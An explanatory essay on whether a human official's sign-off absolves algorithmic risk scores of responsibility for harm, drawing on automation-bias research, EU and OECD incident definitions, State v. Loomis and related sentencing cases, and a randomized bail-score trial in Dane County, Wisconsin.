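# Human sign-off as a defense against attributing harm to algorithmic recommendations

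## What the claim says and what would count against it

Courts, police forces, welfare offices, insurers, banks and employers use software that scores people, ranks them or recommends what to do with them. A person usually makes the final decision. When that decision does harm, those who made or used the software often argue that the software did not cause the harm, because a person made the decision. This argument, the sign-off defense, has come up over prison sentences, arrests after facial recognition matches, denials of medical coverage and rejected job applications. It can mean different things, and each meaning needs its own evidence.

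Suppose a benefits office uses software that gives every claimant a fraud score from 0 to 100. One claimant scores 91 because the software has mixed up her wage records with those of another woman with the same name. An officer sees the score and signs an order suspending her payments, though he could have refused. She falls behind on her rent and loses her flat. The software's vendor tells a reporter that the officer, not its product, suspended the payments.

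The reply is true but incomplete. On one reading, it is a factual claim that the officer would have suspended payment even without the score, perhaps because the claimant's bank statements were inconsistent. Refuting this requires evidence of what he would have done without the score. In a single case, the file may provide that evidence. Reasons he wrote down before the score arrived support the vendor, while a file that contains only the score, or only reasons derived from it, counts heavily against the vendor. Across many cases, a researcher can hide the score for some randomly chosen claimants and compare the decisions.

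The vendor may instead concede that the score made a difference but say that the officer is still responsible for the result because he could have refused it. An experiment showing that scores sway officers does not count against this claim. Evidence about the officer's working conditions would, including how many minutes he had for each file, whether he could see the wage records behind the score, and whether rejecting the score took a supervisor's approval while accepting it took one click. If he lacked the time, information or authority to reach a different result, his review was nominal, and whoever arranged the work that way is responsible. Proof that the vendor or the office knew about the mixed-up records and did nothing would show that it was responsible, whether or not the officer was.

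There is also a legal claim that rules on automated decisions do not cover the tool because it only advises. The best-known rule of this kind, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents and found that 20 of them restrict "solely" automated decisions in this way. He notes that such laws, read literally, do not cover decisions with even nominal human involvement, although the UK's data-protection regulator has said that rubber-stamping a decision is not enough to exempt it. The evidence for or against this legal claim is the wording of the rule and how courts interpret it. A ruling that a score can itself count as the decision would defeat the claim, and courts have considered this question for credit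 scores in Europe and hiring software in the United States.

One answer doesn't determine the others. The officer may have followed the score, deserve all the blame, and have made a decision that no rule on automated decisions covers. In arguments, though, people infer one claim from another. Most often, they note correctly that nobody had to follow the score and conclude that it changed nothing.

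### Agreement and influence

Office records usually show the agreement rate, which is the share of cases in which an official's decision matches a tool's output, for whatever reason. The output is the score, list or recommended action that the tool gives the official. Influence, by contrast, is the difference between what the official decided with the output and what the same official would have decided without it.

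How often a fraud officer agrees with a fraud score doesn't show how much the score influences her. An experienced officer and a good score may pick out the same people independently. An officer who dismisses most high scores may still be heavily influenced if the few she accepts lead her to suspend claimants she would otherwise have paid. A score can even change decisions that don't match it, for instance by making her harsher with everyone in the middle of the range.

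Both sides nevertheless use the agreement rate as if it measured influence. Green reports that developers and managers of risk tools point to overrides (decisions that depart from the output) as evidence that the tool has not replaced human judgment. Conversely, under European and British data-protection guidance, a decision may count as solely automated if humans agree with the system too often. An override shows that the official could reject the output in that case, but it doesn't show how the official reached the other decisions.

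Influence matters because lawyers commonly apply the but-for test, under which something is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If the officer would have paid the claimant without the score of 91, then the score and his signature are both causes of the lost flat. One harm can have any number of but-for causes.

There is good reason to expect algorithmic recommendations to influence people's decisions, even when the recommendations are wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. It can lead a person to fail to act because the system raised no alert (an error of omission) or to follow bad advice despite contrary evidence (an error of commission). In the research Green reviews, experts show the bias too, and it persists after training and explicit instructions to check. Police in London who used a live facial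 recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, people who saw a risk assessment gave risk more weight relative to other considerations, and Green thinks they do this without realizing it.

An official's sincere statement that he made up his own mind is therefore poor evidence for the factual claim. But a general tendency to defer to recommendations cannot establish what happened in a particular case either, and deference is far from universal. Judges in several American jurisdictions have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants. The only way to find out how much a particular tool changed particular decisions is to measure its effect, as a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, attempted to do for bail.

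### Who makes the claim

Makers of risk tools tend to write the defense into their documents before any harm occurs. Northpointe, which developed the COMPAS risk score for criminal defendants, acknowledged that the score can be mistaken and advised staff to use their professional judgment and override it where appropriate. Arnold Ventures, which developed the Public Safety Assessment, a widely discussed bail tool, stressed that judges "are not required to follow" it. Such language gives the vendor an answer if someone sues and protects the product's reputation after an error.

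Human sign-off makes it easier for the deployer, the organisation that uses the tool, to keep using it. When people worried that a child-protection score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, would settle cases by itself, the county's human services department replied that supervisors had full discretion. Green takes another example from other researchers: Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that informs what help job seekers get, but called it a mere "second opinion" when the public raised concerns. A deployer can also treat a harm as one employee's lapse, as Detroit's police chief did after a wrongful arrest that followed a false face match.

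An official's testimony about whether she relied on the tool calls for caution, because she may have a motive to answer either way. A judge or doctor who says the decision was hers protects her professional standing and may help the decision survive an appeal. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let the sentence stand on the ground that the trial court would have imposed it without the risk score. Once a harm is public, however, saying the decision was hers makes her the person to blame, which gives her a motive to say that she relied on the tool.

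### Holding the person to account

There are good reasons to hold the official who signs a decision responsible for it. A court can summon her, ask for her reasons and test them against the file. Her employer can discipline her, and an appeal body can reverse her decision if it finds her reasoning bad. Nobody can do any of this to an algorithmic score. A firm rule that the signer is responsible also gives her more reason to read the file than she would have if she could use the score as a defense.

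Even the critics grant much of this. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls it reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in a way that serves justice. For decades, American aviation law has made the pilot in command "the final authority" over the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot handles. Green sets out the case for discretion at some length before attacking the policies built on it. Public policies have vague and conflicting aims, and officials who apply them to individuals need room to deal with circumstances no rule-writer foresaw, whereas software applies rules fixed in advance.

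Green objects that all this assumes an overseer who can do the job. Policies that call for "meaningful" oversight require a person who can disagree with the output, understands how the software reached it, and weighs it alongside all the other information. On Green's reading of the experiments, people fall short on each requirement. Those who are free to override the software tend to do so in the wrong cases. Explanations can raise trust in an output even when it is wrong, and automation bias makes it harder to weigh the output against other information. He also repeats an older point from research on automation, that an agency adopts software because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

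He also argues that oversight rules themselves cause harm. They legitimise flawed tools, because the promise of human review reduces objections that should have led the agency to fix or drop the tool. They also shift blame from the agency heads and vendors who chose and designed the system to front-line staff who had little say in either, and he thinks this would happen even if the oversight worked. He wants agencies to justify a tool in writing, with evidence that the proposed human check works, and to win public approval before using it.

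Part of Green's argument also bears on the factual claim: a risk score must change some decisions to improve them, and there is no reason to use one that changes none. A vendor who sells a tool on its effects therefore cannot comfortably deny that it has any. A tool that changes no decisions might still be worth buying if it saves time. But according to Green, governments are attracted by the promise of greater accuracy and consistency, and a tool cannot deliver that without changing some decisions.

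His evidence is less decisive on responsibility. Much of it comes from experiments and simulations, and he leaves open how far better design could help, since asking people for a provisional decision before they see the output, for example, can improve results. His finding that officials often override outputs badly also supports the defense in some cases. If an official rejects a sound output and harm follows, the vendor is right to say that the tool did not cause it.

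Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how blame settles on the operator. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator bears the moral and legal responsibility for a failure he had limited control over, and the technology appears sound. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank. Operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which misled them into shutting off the emergency pumps, and headlines blamed human error.

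Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the automation handed control to the pilots, and they failed to recover from a stall. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, monitoring more than flying. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. So if an accident arises in the handover, only the pilot can have failed. Much the same is true when a risk score passes its accuracy tests and the trouble lies in how busy officials read it.

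The analogy has limits, because blame does not always fall on the operator. After the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the lawsuits were against the manufacturer, because months of inquiry had exposed a software error that technicians could not see. Elish also writes about public perceptions of fault, mostly in America, and not about theories of legal liability. Whether an official is in a crumple zone depends on what she could have known and done, so a judge with an afternoon to read a file is in a different position from a pilot with four minutes.

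One can reject the defense and still hold the human fully responsible. Suppose the benefits officer had an hour, the wage records on his desk and full authority to pay, but did not check the records. He is fully responsible for the suspension. But he would have paid without the false 91, so the score was also a cause, and his responsibility does not rule out attributing the harm to it as well. If the office dismisses him and keeps the software, the next officer will get the same kind of score.

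### What an incident register should record

Anyone who keeps a register of AI failures has to decide whether to accept the sign-off defense, because accepting it would exclude any harm where a person had signed. Under the two most prominent official definitions, human sign-off does not exclude a harm. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the definition of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. "Use" includes use outside the intended purpose and misuse, deliberate or not.

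The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers, meaning those who develop AI systems and put them on the market, to report any "serious incident" involving a high-risk system. The Act's definition also requires a causal link. The incident or malfunction must be one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights.

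So both definitions cover indirect harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) makes clear that an intervening human decision does not break the causal link. It adopts a but-for test, softened to allow for likelihood. Its examples of indirect causation include a doctor's wrong diagnosis after a faulty image analysis and a loan refused because a credit score wrongly marked the applicant as unreliable.

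The same draft still leaves room for the defense. It excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users", and a vendor could argue that the benefits officer's failure to check falls into that category. The argument looks weak given what psychologists know about automation bias, since over-reliance is about the most predictable error a user can make, and the draft keeps "reasonably foreseeable misuse" within scope. But the provider, which gains most from the sign-off defense, is the first to decide whether it applies. The duty to report arises once the provider has established a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one, with an outer limit that is normally 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of the incident.

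The draft also reads the duty narrowly, making a rights infringement reportable only if it interferes significantly with protected rights "on a large scale". This could leave out a single wrongful arrest or suspended benefit, whatever its cause. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the core high-risk rules for stand-alone systems until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. These systems include AI for employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. The postponed rules determine which systems count as high-risk, so the reporting duty will probably catch few such cases before then.

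*Incident 896* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms, shows the difficulty in practice. It draws on a January 2025 Washington Post investigation and concerns at least eight people whom American police reportedly arrested after relying on facial recognition matches without adequate corroboration. One of them, Christopher Gatlin of Missouri, spent more than 16 months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. According to the entry, officers bypassed investigative standards. The OECD definition still covers the case because misuse is a kind of use, but under the Commission's draft a vendor could at least argue that the officers' conduct was unexpected.

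The entry names both the police departments and the face-matching systems. Its machine-generated classification gives the main cause as "Human" but the type of risk as "Lack of capability or robustness", a category of AI system failure. Both can be correct, but a reader who counted only the entries with "AI" as the main cause would miss all eight arrests. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) offers a more promising format. Alongside 29 reporting criteria, it has a taxonomy of possible links between a system and an incident, which suits a shared cause better than a field that allows only one cause.

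## State v. Loomis: a sentencing judge and a risk score

In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sent Eric Loomis to prison, citing among his reasons a high score from COMPAS, Northpointe's risk tool. Loomis argued that using the score made his sentence unlawful. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed. The court held that the judge had other reasons that supported the sentence, so the score was not "determinative", meaning that it had not settled the decision. This ruling turns the sign-off defense into a rule of law. The judge explained the sentence once before anyone had challenged the score and once afterwards, so the case also allows a check on the facts.

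### The plea and the presentence report

The charges arose from a drive-by shooting in La Crosse on February 11, 2013. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car while another man, Michael Vang, fired from it. Loomis said he had driven it only later that night. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, which together carried up to seventeen and a half years in prison. The prosecution dismissed the other three charges but "read them in", which let the judge weigh them at sentencing.

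An agent of Wisconsin's Department of Corrections then wrote a presentence report, which gives a judge the offender's background, and attached a COMPAS assessment. The assessment had three bars, each on a scale from one to ten, for the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. Loomis was high on all three. The agent also explained that the scores were meant to identify offenders who would benefit from treatment or other help, and to guide what to work on during their supervision. The agent added that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

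At the sentencing hearing on August 12, 2013, the prosecutor, Julie Nelson, used the risk scores to argue about the sentence anyway. She told Judge Scott Horne that the report showed a "high risk of violence, high risk of recidivism, high pre-trial risk", and that all of these were factors in choosing the right sentence.

### How COMPAS produces a score

Northpointe did not build COMPAS for judges. *Machine Bias* (2016), an investigation by the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica, reports testimony that Tim Brennan, who co-founded the company, gave in another Wisconsin case. He said he had wanted to stay away from the courts and became more open to their using it only when he saw how many decisions they make.

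*Algorithmic Injustice* (Freeman, 2016), a critique of the Loomis ruling, describes how the risk scores are produced. Staff collect answers to 137 questions from the offender and from criminal records, on subjects from past arrests to friends, work and anger. The software computes a raw score on each scale and ranks it from 1 to 10 against a "norm group" of other offenders. A 1 means that the raw score falls in the lowest tenth of the group, and Northpointe calls scores of 8 or more high. A high score therefore places a person above at least 70% of the group. It does not give his chance of reoffending, which could still be modest if most of the group were unlikely to reoffend.

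Only some of the 137 questions count toward the risk bars. In their *Brief of Plaintiff-Respondent*, the State's lawyers, Schimel and Remington (2016), noted that Loomis's expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the risk assessment used only current age, age at first offense and criminal history. Northpointe's user guide describes a score based largely on criminal history, with limited use of factors such as drug use and criminal associates. Neither the judge nor the defense could see how much each item counted, because Northpointe treats the weights as a trade secret. Thompson pointed out that the judge did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

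The evidence on accuracy was mixed. Wisconsin had not tested the tool on its own population when the court ruled. A 2010 study for California's prison department found an accuracy of 0.70 for the general scale, which just meets the usual standard (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but the violence scale fell short. ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and followed them for two years. Of those COMPAS marked as likely to reoffend, 61% were arrested again. Among people who did not reoffend, 44.9% of black defendants had received a higher-risk label, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Northpointe disputes the analysis. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections told staff that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision would score medium or high for violence even if he had never committed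 a violent offense.

### The judge's two explanations

When the case reached the US Supreme Court, Wisconsin's attorney general and solicitor general, Schimel and Tseytlin, attached a transcript of Horne's reasons to their *Brief in Opposition* (2017). Horne began with Loomis's chaotic childhood and his girlfriend's account of him as a good father. He then went through Loomis's criminal record, which included 2002 convictions for sexual assault and carrying a concealed weapon, and noted that the authorities had revoked his supervision in 2007 and 2008. Loomis had left prison in December, and the shooting happened in February. Horne did not believe Loomis's account of that night and called the crime extremely serious.

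The judge turned to COMPAS only after that, telling Loomis that it identified him "as an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime and because Loomis's history, his record on supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized" suggested an extremely high risk of reoffending. He imposed consecutive terms of two and four years of confinement for the two charges, followed by five years of supervision. A separate drug conviction added two and a half years of confinement, which is why some accounts give the total as eight and a half years.

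On January 6, 2015, almost seventeen months after the sentence, Horne denied Loomis's request for a new sentencing hearing. He said he had based his view of Loomis on the usual sentencing factors and used COMPAS to support it. If the report had never mentioned the tool, he said, "the sentence would have been exactly the same".

The two statements are consistent, because a judge can cite a score even when the other reasons would have been enough for the same decision. But Horne's remarks in 2013 do not show that the score was unnecessary. He gave it as a reason on a par with Loomis's history, and did not claim that he could have done without it until he answered the challenge.

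### What the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided

Loomis appealed on the grounds of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He argued that he could not check the score because its formula was secret, and that sentencing him with a score built from group data violated his right to an individual sentence. The justices replied that he could check the 21 answers about his record listed in the report, including twelve arrests and four new charges while on probation, and could use other evidence to argue that the score was wrong. They agreed that a sentence determined by group data would raise constitutional problems, but said that a judge who weighed the score with other evidence could disregard it where it did not fit the person. They modeled this on the Department of Corrections, which expects its staff to disagree with the assessment in about 10% of cases.

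Loomis also objected that COMPAS takes account of gender. The parties disagreed about how it does so, because the method is secret. The court held that using gender makes the tool more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that Horne relied on gender. In support, the justices quoted Horne's list of reasons, which included the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools but not gender. This part of the reasoning is weak, because a judge who uses a score also uses whatever went into it, whether or not he mentions it.

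The court then limited how judges may use risk scores. They may not use a score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They may use it to help decide whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, as long as it is not the deciding factor, and they must explain what other factors independently support the sentence. In Loomis's case the permitted and prohibited uses are hard to tell apart, because a judge who rules out probation as unsafe has also decided on prison.

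The justices also required five written warnings in any presentence report that contains a COMPAS score:

- Northpointe has kept the method secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the tool rates minority offenders as high risk disproportionately.
- The tool compares people with a national sample and nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, while populations change and the tool needs constant checking.
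- Its developers meant it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Horne had sentenced Loomis without these warnings. The justices decided that this did not matter because Horne said in 2015 that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. They also relied on what he said then to conclude that he "essentially gave it little or no weight". The rules of appeal helped the State, because a defendant who says that a judge relied on an improper factor has to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS. He argued that the score should not have been part of the sentencing at all. The court's conclusion therefore means that Loomis failed to prove that the score affected his sentence, which is weaker than a finding that it had no effect.

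Loomis's lawyer, Rosenberg (2015), wrote in his *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* that the court of appeals had found that Horne did rely on COMPAS, before it sent the case to the Wisconsin Supreme Court.

### "Consider" and "rely"

Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Shirley Abrahamson wanted trial judges who consider a risk score to do more, by setting out on the record its strengths, its weaknesses and its relevance to the defendant. She also admitted that her court had not understood COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, yet they had refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe.

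In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack was concerned that the majority used "consider" and "rely" as if they meant the same thing. She wanted to make clear that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. She took her definitions from a 1974 Webster's dictionary, in which to rely is "to be dependent" or "to place full confidence", and to consider is to observe, contemplate or weigh.

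Roggensack's distinction between considering a score and relying on it concerns the judge's attitude, but it does not separate scores that change sentences from scores that don't. Weighing a factor would be pointless if it could never change the outcome. Suppose a judge is torn between four years and five, weighs a high score along with everything else, and settles on five. She has not depended on the score or placed full confidence in it, so on Roggensack's definitions she has only considered it. If she would have chosen four years without it, the score still added a year to the sentence.

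The State changed how it described the COMPAS report's role as the case went on. In January 2016, Schimel and Remington defended "the circuit court's reliance on the COMPAS report" and called the report's measure of risk more accurate than any other method. A year later, Schimel and Tseytlin asked the US Supreme Court not to take the case. They framed the question as whether a judge may consider a risk assessment without basing the sentence on it, and wrote that Horne had based the sentence "entirely upon independent considerations". They also described his remark about high risk to the community as his only reference to the COMPAS report, although in his next sentence, which they quoted, he gave "risk assessment tools" as a reason for refusing probation. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, which left the Wisconsin judgment in place but was not a ruling on its merits.

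The State's positions can be reconciled because an accurate score may be redundant in a particular case. But scores can't improve sentencing if they are redundant in every case.

### Whether the sentence would have been the same

Loomis's record could have supported a prison sentence without any score, which is the State's best point. He had been out of prison for two months and had repeatedly broken the terms of his supervision, and Horne believed that he had knowingly taken part in a shooting. Even his own lawyer proposed a year and a half of confinement. Probation, the one thing that Horne expressly linked to the risk tools, was hardly a realistic option. In considering the length of the sentence, Horne also compared Loomis with Vang, for whom the State was recommending ten years. Horne said that Loomis should get less because he had played the smaller part.

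Horne had also shown that he could admit when a factor had affected a sentence. In sentencing Loomis for the drug offense, he had treated a person's death after Loomis supplied the pills as an aggravating factor. Both sides later agreed that nothing connected the death to Loomis's actions, and Horne amended the sentence.

Still, the only direct evidence that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without the score is Horne's own word, given while Loomis was asking him to undo his decision. Horne may have been sincere, but that is little evidence that the score did not sway him. That he mentioned COMPAS near the end of his reasons, which the State's lawyers gave some emphasis, is also weak evidence. The agent had dated the report three weeks before the hearing, so Horne had probably seen the three high bars before he discussed Loomis's childhood, his record or the shooting.

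The risk score had the most room to influence the length of the sentence. The Department of Corrections had recommended a year and a half of confinement on one count and two to three years on the other. Horne imposed two years on the first and four on the second. The department had left out the extra penalty for repeat offenders, which may explain the difference. Horne said that the terms reflected the gravity of the crime and "the risk that you pose to the public", and he could have judged that risk from the record alone. But a judge who may choose any term up to a high maximum can't know, a year and a half later, that he would have chosen six years rather than five and a half without the score.

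Horne also claimed that the score corroborated what he already thought. Corroboration requires independent evidence, and the software computes the score mostly from a man's arrests and failed supervision, which are already in his record. The score does add a comparison with the records of many other offenders, but a judge who counts the record and the score as separate reasons is counting many of the same arrests twice. This overlap also makes it more believable that the score changed little, since anyone who had read the record already knew most of what had produced the score.

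So Loomis would very probably have gone to prison without COMPAS, but whether he would have got six years is unknown. ProPublica reported that Wisconsin had stopped putting the scores in presentence reports until the court decided the case. Researchers might have learned more about the tool's usual influence by comparing sentences from before and during that pause than from a judge's recollection, although the comparison could not have settled whether the score affected Loomis's own sentence.

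None of this makes Horne less responsible for the sentence. He knew little about how the tool worked, but he had the file, went through it in open court, and could have ignored the risk score. Unlike an official whose review is nominal, he had the time and power to disagree. The department and the prosecutor were also responsible, to a lesser degree. The department gave him the score while saying that it should not decide imprisonment, and the prosecutor invited him to use it in choosing the sentence.

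### Paul Zilly's extra six months

Another Wisconsin judge gave the opposite answer. Paul Zilly, a construction worker with a long methamphetamine habit, had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor recommended a year in county jail followed by supervision, and Zilly's lawyer agreed. At the hearing in Barron County on February 15, 2013, Judge James Babler had COMPAS scores that rated Zilly a high risk for violent crime and a medium risk for reoffending in general. Babler said the risk assessment "is about as bad as it could be". He rejected the deal and sentenced Zilly to two years in state prison and three years of supervision.

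A public defender appealed and called Brennan as a witness. Brennan testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing and did not like the idea of COMPAS being the sole evidence for a decision. On November 14, 2013, Babler cut the prison term to eighteen months. He said that without COMPAS he would likely have given "one year, six months".

By Babler's own estimate, the score had added six months to the sentence. Any doubts about Horne's statement apply here too, because Babler was also looking back, and he had just heard the tool's creator speak against relying on it alone. His statement deserves somewhat more trust than Horne's because it counted against his own earlier decision. Even so, his figure may be too low. He had known the score for nine months when he chose eighteen months, which was still longer than the jail term both sides had proposed. If he rejected the deal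 partly because of the score, its effect was larger than he thought.

At the Loomis argument, the State's lawyer said that Wisconsin did not want judges to see a 10 on COMPAS and impose the maximum for that reason. ProPublica overstates the similarity when it calls this almost exactly what happened to Zilly, because by his own account Babler would have imposed most of the sentence without the score. The case shows that a score can lengthen a sentence without being the whole reason for it.

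This exposes a gap in the Loomis test. The test requires that the other reasons *could* justify the sentence without the score, but not that they *would* have led the judge to the same sentence. Where the law allows a wide range of terms, a sentence can meet this requirement even if the score changed it. If Zilly's crime and record could justify either eighteen months or two years, an appeal court looking only for independent support would have let either stand. The score's effect on his sentence came to light because Babler acknowledged it.

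### The same test in Indiana

The Wisconsin justices drew on an Indiana ruling from six years earlier. Anthony Malenchik had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. The probation department reported that he had scored 41, in the high-risk category, on the LSI-R, a questionnaire about criminal history, work, family and attitudes. The trial judge mentioned the score twice and sentenced him to six years, two of them suspended. The sentence for receiving stolen property alone was three years, the most the law allowed and double the advisory term.

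In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana*, Justice Dickson (2010) wrote for the Indiana Supreme Court that such scores may inform a judge's decision but do not replace it. The court upheld the sentence because other evidence independently supported it, including Malenchik's record, his dishonesty and his being on probation when he committed the crime.

The court upheld Malenchik's sentence without knowing how the sentencing judge had used the score. The court reporter had typed one of the judge's remarks without enough punctuation to make its meaning clear. The judge may have said that Malenchik's risk of reoffending was quite high according to the tests, in which case he used the score to judge how dangerous Malenchik was. Or he may have said that the risk was quite high, and that according to the tests there were a number of things to do for Malenchik, in which case he used the score to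 plan treatment. Dickson wrote in a footnote that the court did not know which he meant.

In a companion case, the trial judge had disregarded the defendant's LSI-R score. The Indiana Supreme Court found no error in that either, according to Case Clips (2010), a digest of opinions from the state's court administration. The court repeated that a score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance, and that it serves to help the judge evaluate the other evidence. Indiana judges may therefore cite a score or ignore it, and the sentence can stand either way if the rest of the file supports it. The state's appeal courts have kept to this approach. In a later case, *Morrell v. State*, the judges cited *Malenchik* for the rule on how to treat scores at sentencing, according to an excerpt on the legal database vLex.

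The rule gives defendants limited protection. A sentence would be vulnerable on appeal in either state if the judge gave no reason except the score, but it is fairly safe if the judge cites the record first and the score second, however much the score actually influenced the decision. The rule may still do some good, since a judge who has to state independent reasons must at least look for them.

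### What the warnings can do

Wisconsin's written warnings are meant to influence how much weight a judge gives the score in the first place, which appeals cannot do. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis* (2017), argues that the warnings will probably fail. A judge who reads that studies "have raised questions" about minority offenders' scores doesn't learn which studies or how serious the problem is, so she doesn't know how far to discount the score. She cannot work it out herself because the method is secret. Much of the legal profession is urging judges to use such tools, and some states require it. The comment also points to anchoring, the tendency to shift later judgments toward a number one has already seen. A judge may lengthen a sentence after seeing an unexpectedly high score without realizing that the score influenced her.

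The law professor Danielle Citron made a related objection when the ruling came out. She said that people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect the system has malfunctioned, according to *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016), a notice from the privacy advocacy group EPIC. If she is right, a warning could make a judge doubt the score without removing its influence on the sentence.

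Christopher Slobogin, who directs the criminal justice program at Vanderbilt Law School, told ProPublica that the opinion was among the most sophisticated judicial treatments of risk tools to date. But he doubted that judges could comply with it. Other things being equal, he said, a person with a high score is much less likely to get the minimum sentence or to stay out of prison, even if the court says the score can't be the determinative factor.

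In *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, equivant (the name Northpointe adopted in 2017) announced that the state could go on using COMPAS "to aid judges with sentencing decisions", and that the score had not been determinative for Loomis. Both statements are accurate, but a customer could easily take the second to mean that the score had made no difference, which the court's test does not establish.

The critics' case is also incomplete, because it rests mostly on general research about how people treat numbers and expert advice. Neither Citron nor the Harvard comment presents data on how Wisconsin judges use COMPAS scores, with or without the warnings. Slobogin's prediction is also hard to test from court records, because defendants with high scores tend to have long criminal histories, and judges would sentence many of them more harshly anyway. Separating the effect of the score from that of the history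 takes a randomized trial, such as the one researchers ran in Dane County with a bail score.

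## The Dane County trial: what changed when the score was shown

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, received a risk assessment in a random half of its bail hearings. Researchers at Harvard's Access to Justice Lab designed the trial with the county. Random assignment should make the people in the two halves similar, so a systematic difference in the decisions can be attributed to showing the assessment. Nobody could make that comparison in *Loomis*, where the court had only the judge's own account of what he would have done without the assessment.

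### What the commissioner had in front of him

Soon after an arrest, a judicial officer called a commissioner decides how the arrested person can leave jail before trial. A person released on a signature bond signs a promise to return to court and pays nothing. With cash bail, the person must deposit money with the court first, and Wisconsin has no bail bond companies to put it up. State law makes it so hard to hold someone without bail that Dane County officials didn't try. A commissioner who had doubts about releasing someone set cash bail instead, knowing that a high amount might keep the person in jail.

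*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) reports that each hearing took three to seven minutes and that the commissioner usually saw 20 to 40 people in an afternoon. He had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, could look up court records on a computer, and heard from a prosecutor and a public defender.

The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, developed with funding from Arnold Ventures. It uses a person's age, current charge and criminal history to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of new criminal activity, plus a yes-or-no flag for violence. A second step, which the county had adapted to its own policies, turned these into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail and a level of supervision. The commissioner received a printout of the predictions,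 the recommendation and the criminal history behind them, and was free to ignore all of it.

In even-numbered cases, staff gave copies of the printout to the commissioner and both lawyers, and in odd-numbered cases the software blocked staff from printing one.

One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the vast majority of the cases. He told the researchers that he looked first at the score for missing court, then at whether the person already had a pending case, then at the score for new crime. He paid less attention to the recommendation, which he suspected came from a hurried debate about community standards. But he often asked the lawyers to explain why they wanted something different from the recommendation on the printout, so it could also affect his decision through their arguments.

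The tool had a more direct role in supervision. Hanson decided whether to refer a person to the county's pretrial office, but commissioners rarely if ever chose the level of supervision. In cases with a printout, the office applied the level the tool recommended, so neither Hanson nor the office's staff chose it. In the other cases, the staff used their own judgment.

### Agreement with a hidden recommendation

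Staff calculated a recommendation for every case, including those in which the commissioner never saw it. Decisions made with and without sight of the recommendation can therefore be compared, which ordinary office records don't allow. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) counts how often the decision matched the recommendation in each group, using 1,891 first arrests from the trial's first year.

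| Recommendation | Decision | Hidden (943 cases) | Shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| **Agreement rate** | | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |

The decision matched the recommendation in 659 of 943 cases (69.9%) when the recommendation was hidden and in 716 of 948 (75.5%) when it was shown. The net influence is the difference, about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10 points.

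So the commissioner would have agreed with the tool in most of these cases without seeing its recommendation. Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance, because he mostly set signature bonds and the tool mostly recommended them. A commissioner who set cash bail as often as Hanson's court did, but for people picked at random, would still have matched the hidden recommendation about 57% of the time.

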